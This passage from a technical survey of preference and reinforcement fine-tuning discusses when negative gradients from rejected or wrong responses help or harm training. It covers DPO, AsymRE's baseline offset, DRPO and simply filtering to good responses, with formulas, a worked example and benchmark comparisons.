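Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that when an annotator mislabels a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, DPO's early fading limits the harm, whereas HyPO continues to train on the error. HyPO gives the chosen and rejected gradients equal weight, so it does not prevent likelihood displacement.

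### Training on good responses alone

A developer can avoid all these problems by discarding the rejected responses and fine-tuning only on the chosen ones. In the earliest broad comparison, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that methods with a negative gradient, or with samples from the current model, generally did better than maximum-likelihood training on fixed data. They argue that these methods can move probability between particular responses faster than maximum likelihood can.

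*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examines when during training the negative part of DPO is useful. Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and collected the finished models' answers to held-out prompts. They then measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative parts of the DPO update would each have made those answers more likely.

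On prompts like those in the training data, the positive part of the gradient moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part did not clearly do so. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative part moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. This could help explain why DPO sometimes generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, although a model's final answers are not necessarily good.

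The experimenters then removed each part during the phase when it was moving the model away from its final answers, which was early in training for the negative part and late for the positive part. Win rates fell in both cases, so the negative gradient seemed to improve the result even when it opposed the overall direction of training.

A second experiment in the same paper complicates this finding. It starts with only DPO's positive part and gradually shifts the weight until only the negative part remains. Like the ablation, this schedule weakens or removes the negative part early on, yet it beat ordinary DPO on three models, with three runs each. Unlike the ablation, it doubles the positive part at the start, which may have compensated. The results do not settle whether DPO needs a negative gradient from the beginning.

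### How much weight should failures carry?

Developers can also reduce the weight of the negative samples without discarding them. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study this for answers that come from an older copy of the model. Their method, AsymRE, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-likelihood by

r(y) − V

where r(y) is the answer's reward and V is an adjustable baseline. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, V = 0 gives supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. Raising V to 1 trains only on the wrong ones.

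When the samples come from the current model, the baseline does not change the average update. With older samples it does, because their frequencies no longer match the current model's probabilities. Arnal and colleagues prove where training ends if every possible answer has its own logit. Let μ(y) be the answer's frequency in the data and V_μ the average reward. For V below V_μ, the final probabilities are

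π\*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V_μ − V)

where τ makes them add up to one. Suppose the data contain two correct answers, A and B, with frequencies of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer C with a frequency of 0.2. The average reward is then 0.8.

| Baseline V | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
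| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once C is gone, a stronger negative gradient only takes probability from B, which is also correct. This does not lower the reward on a single problem. But a language model has to solve many problems with the same weights, so Arnal and colleagues expect the loss of diversity to cause overfitting.

They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. An older copy of the model, refreshed every 250 steps, generated eight answers to each problem. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers plus an offset. Accuracy generally improved as the offset rose towards 0, but training collapsed at 0 and above. When they repeated the experiment with seven runs per setting, all seven collapsed at an offset of 0, while training was stable at −0.1.

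Arnal and colleagues therefore suggest an offset of about −0.1, which keeps most of the negative gradient. If four of the eight answers are correct, an offset of 0 gives the correct and wrong answers a total weight of 4 each. An offset of −0.1 gives the correct answers a total of 4.4 and the wrong answers 3.6.

A lower baseline can also teach the model to repeat wrong answers, because if all eight answers are wrong, each still gets a weight of +0.1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the offset as adding imitation of the older model's answers to ordinary REINFORCE. Part of AsymRE's stability may therefore come from staying close to the data rather than from giving failures less weight.

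*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that a baseline guarantees stability only if it is no higher than the worst reward, which leaves no negative samples. The three-answer example supports this concern. With V = 0.5, the probabilities settle, but C's logit keeps falling at a constant rate relative to the others because the loss is still unbounded below. In a network with shared weights, that drift could affect other outputs.

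AsymRE had mixed results in an outside test. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO, a form of REINFORCE that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. When trained on old samples, AsymRE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. But AsymRE did worse than GRPO on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, scoring 14.2% against 18.5% on AIME 2025.

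### When filtering is enough

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, give a condition for when negative samples can teach a model something that positive ones do not. Let m₊ be the distribution of answers among the positive samples, m₋ the distribution among the negative ones, and ρ the total negative weight divided by the total positive weight. If ρ is below 1, training has a stable point at

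m₊ + [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (m₊ − m₋)

provided that this gives every answer a probability above zero. Suppose an answer makes up 10% of the positive samples and 60% of the negative ones. Training on the positive samples alone would leave its probability at 0.10. With ρ = 0.1, the stable value is 0.044, and once ρ reaches 1/6, the probability falls towards zero without settling. At ρ = 1, training has no stable point unless m₊ and m₋ are equal. This is the case in AsymRE with an offset of 0, where the positive and negative weights cancel.

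An answer that occurs only among the negative samples has no stable probability above zero, however small ρ is. Rejected responses in offline preference data usually occur only as negatives. A little negative training may usefully make such a response less likely, but after that only a fading weight or the end of training limits how far its probability falls.

Huo and colleagues designed an artificial task in which the best action lay beyond the positive samples, in the direction away from nearby failures. A moderate negative weight raised the reward above what positive samples alone achieved, while a large one caused collapse. The experiment shows that negative samples can help when they indicate the direction of better actions, but it does not measure how often they do so in real data.

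They also compared methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct repeatedly on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect responses that the model had not generated. Their method, DRPO, keeps the negative gradient at full strength until a response becomes unlikely, then shrinks it in proportion to a power of the response's probability.

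| Method | Puzzles solved within eight attempts (%) | Valid expressions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 14.0 | – |
| AsymRE | 14.4 | 99.5 |
| Variant of Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE | 14.4 | 99.1 |
| DRPO | 15.7 | 99.4 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 66.2 |

On this task, filtering achieved most of what the best method did. DPO did much worse than filtering, even though it started from a model already trained briefly on the puzzles. The differences among the other methods are small. Huo and colleagues took the figure for training on correct responses only from the best setting in a search with two runs, and they tested a single small model.

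Filtering is therefore a sensible first choice when the failures come from another source, the good responses cover what the model should do, and the developer plans many passes over the data. A negative gradient helps more when the model still makes the mistakes, because lowering their probability then changes what it writes. This is true at the start of most unlearning, when the model is still likely to produce the unwanted text. It is also true in reinforcement learning with fresh samples, and in preference training if the rejected responses come from a recent copy of the model. Even then, the two responses in a pair need to differ enough to avoid likelihood displacement.
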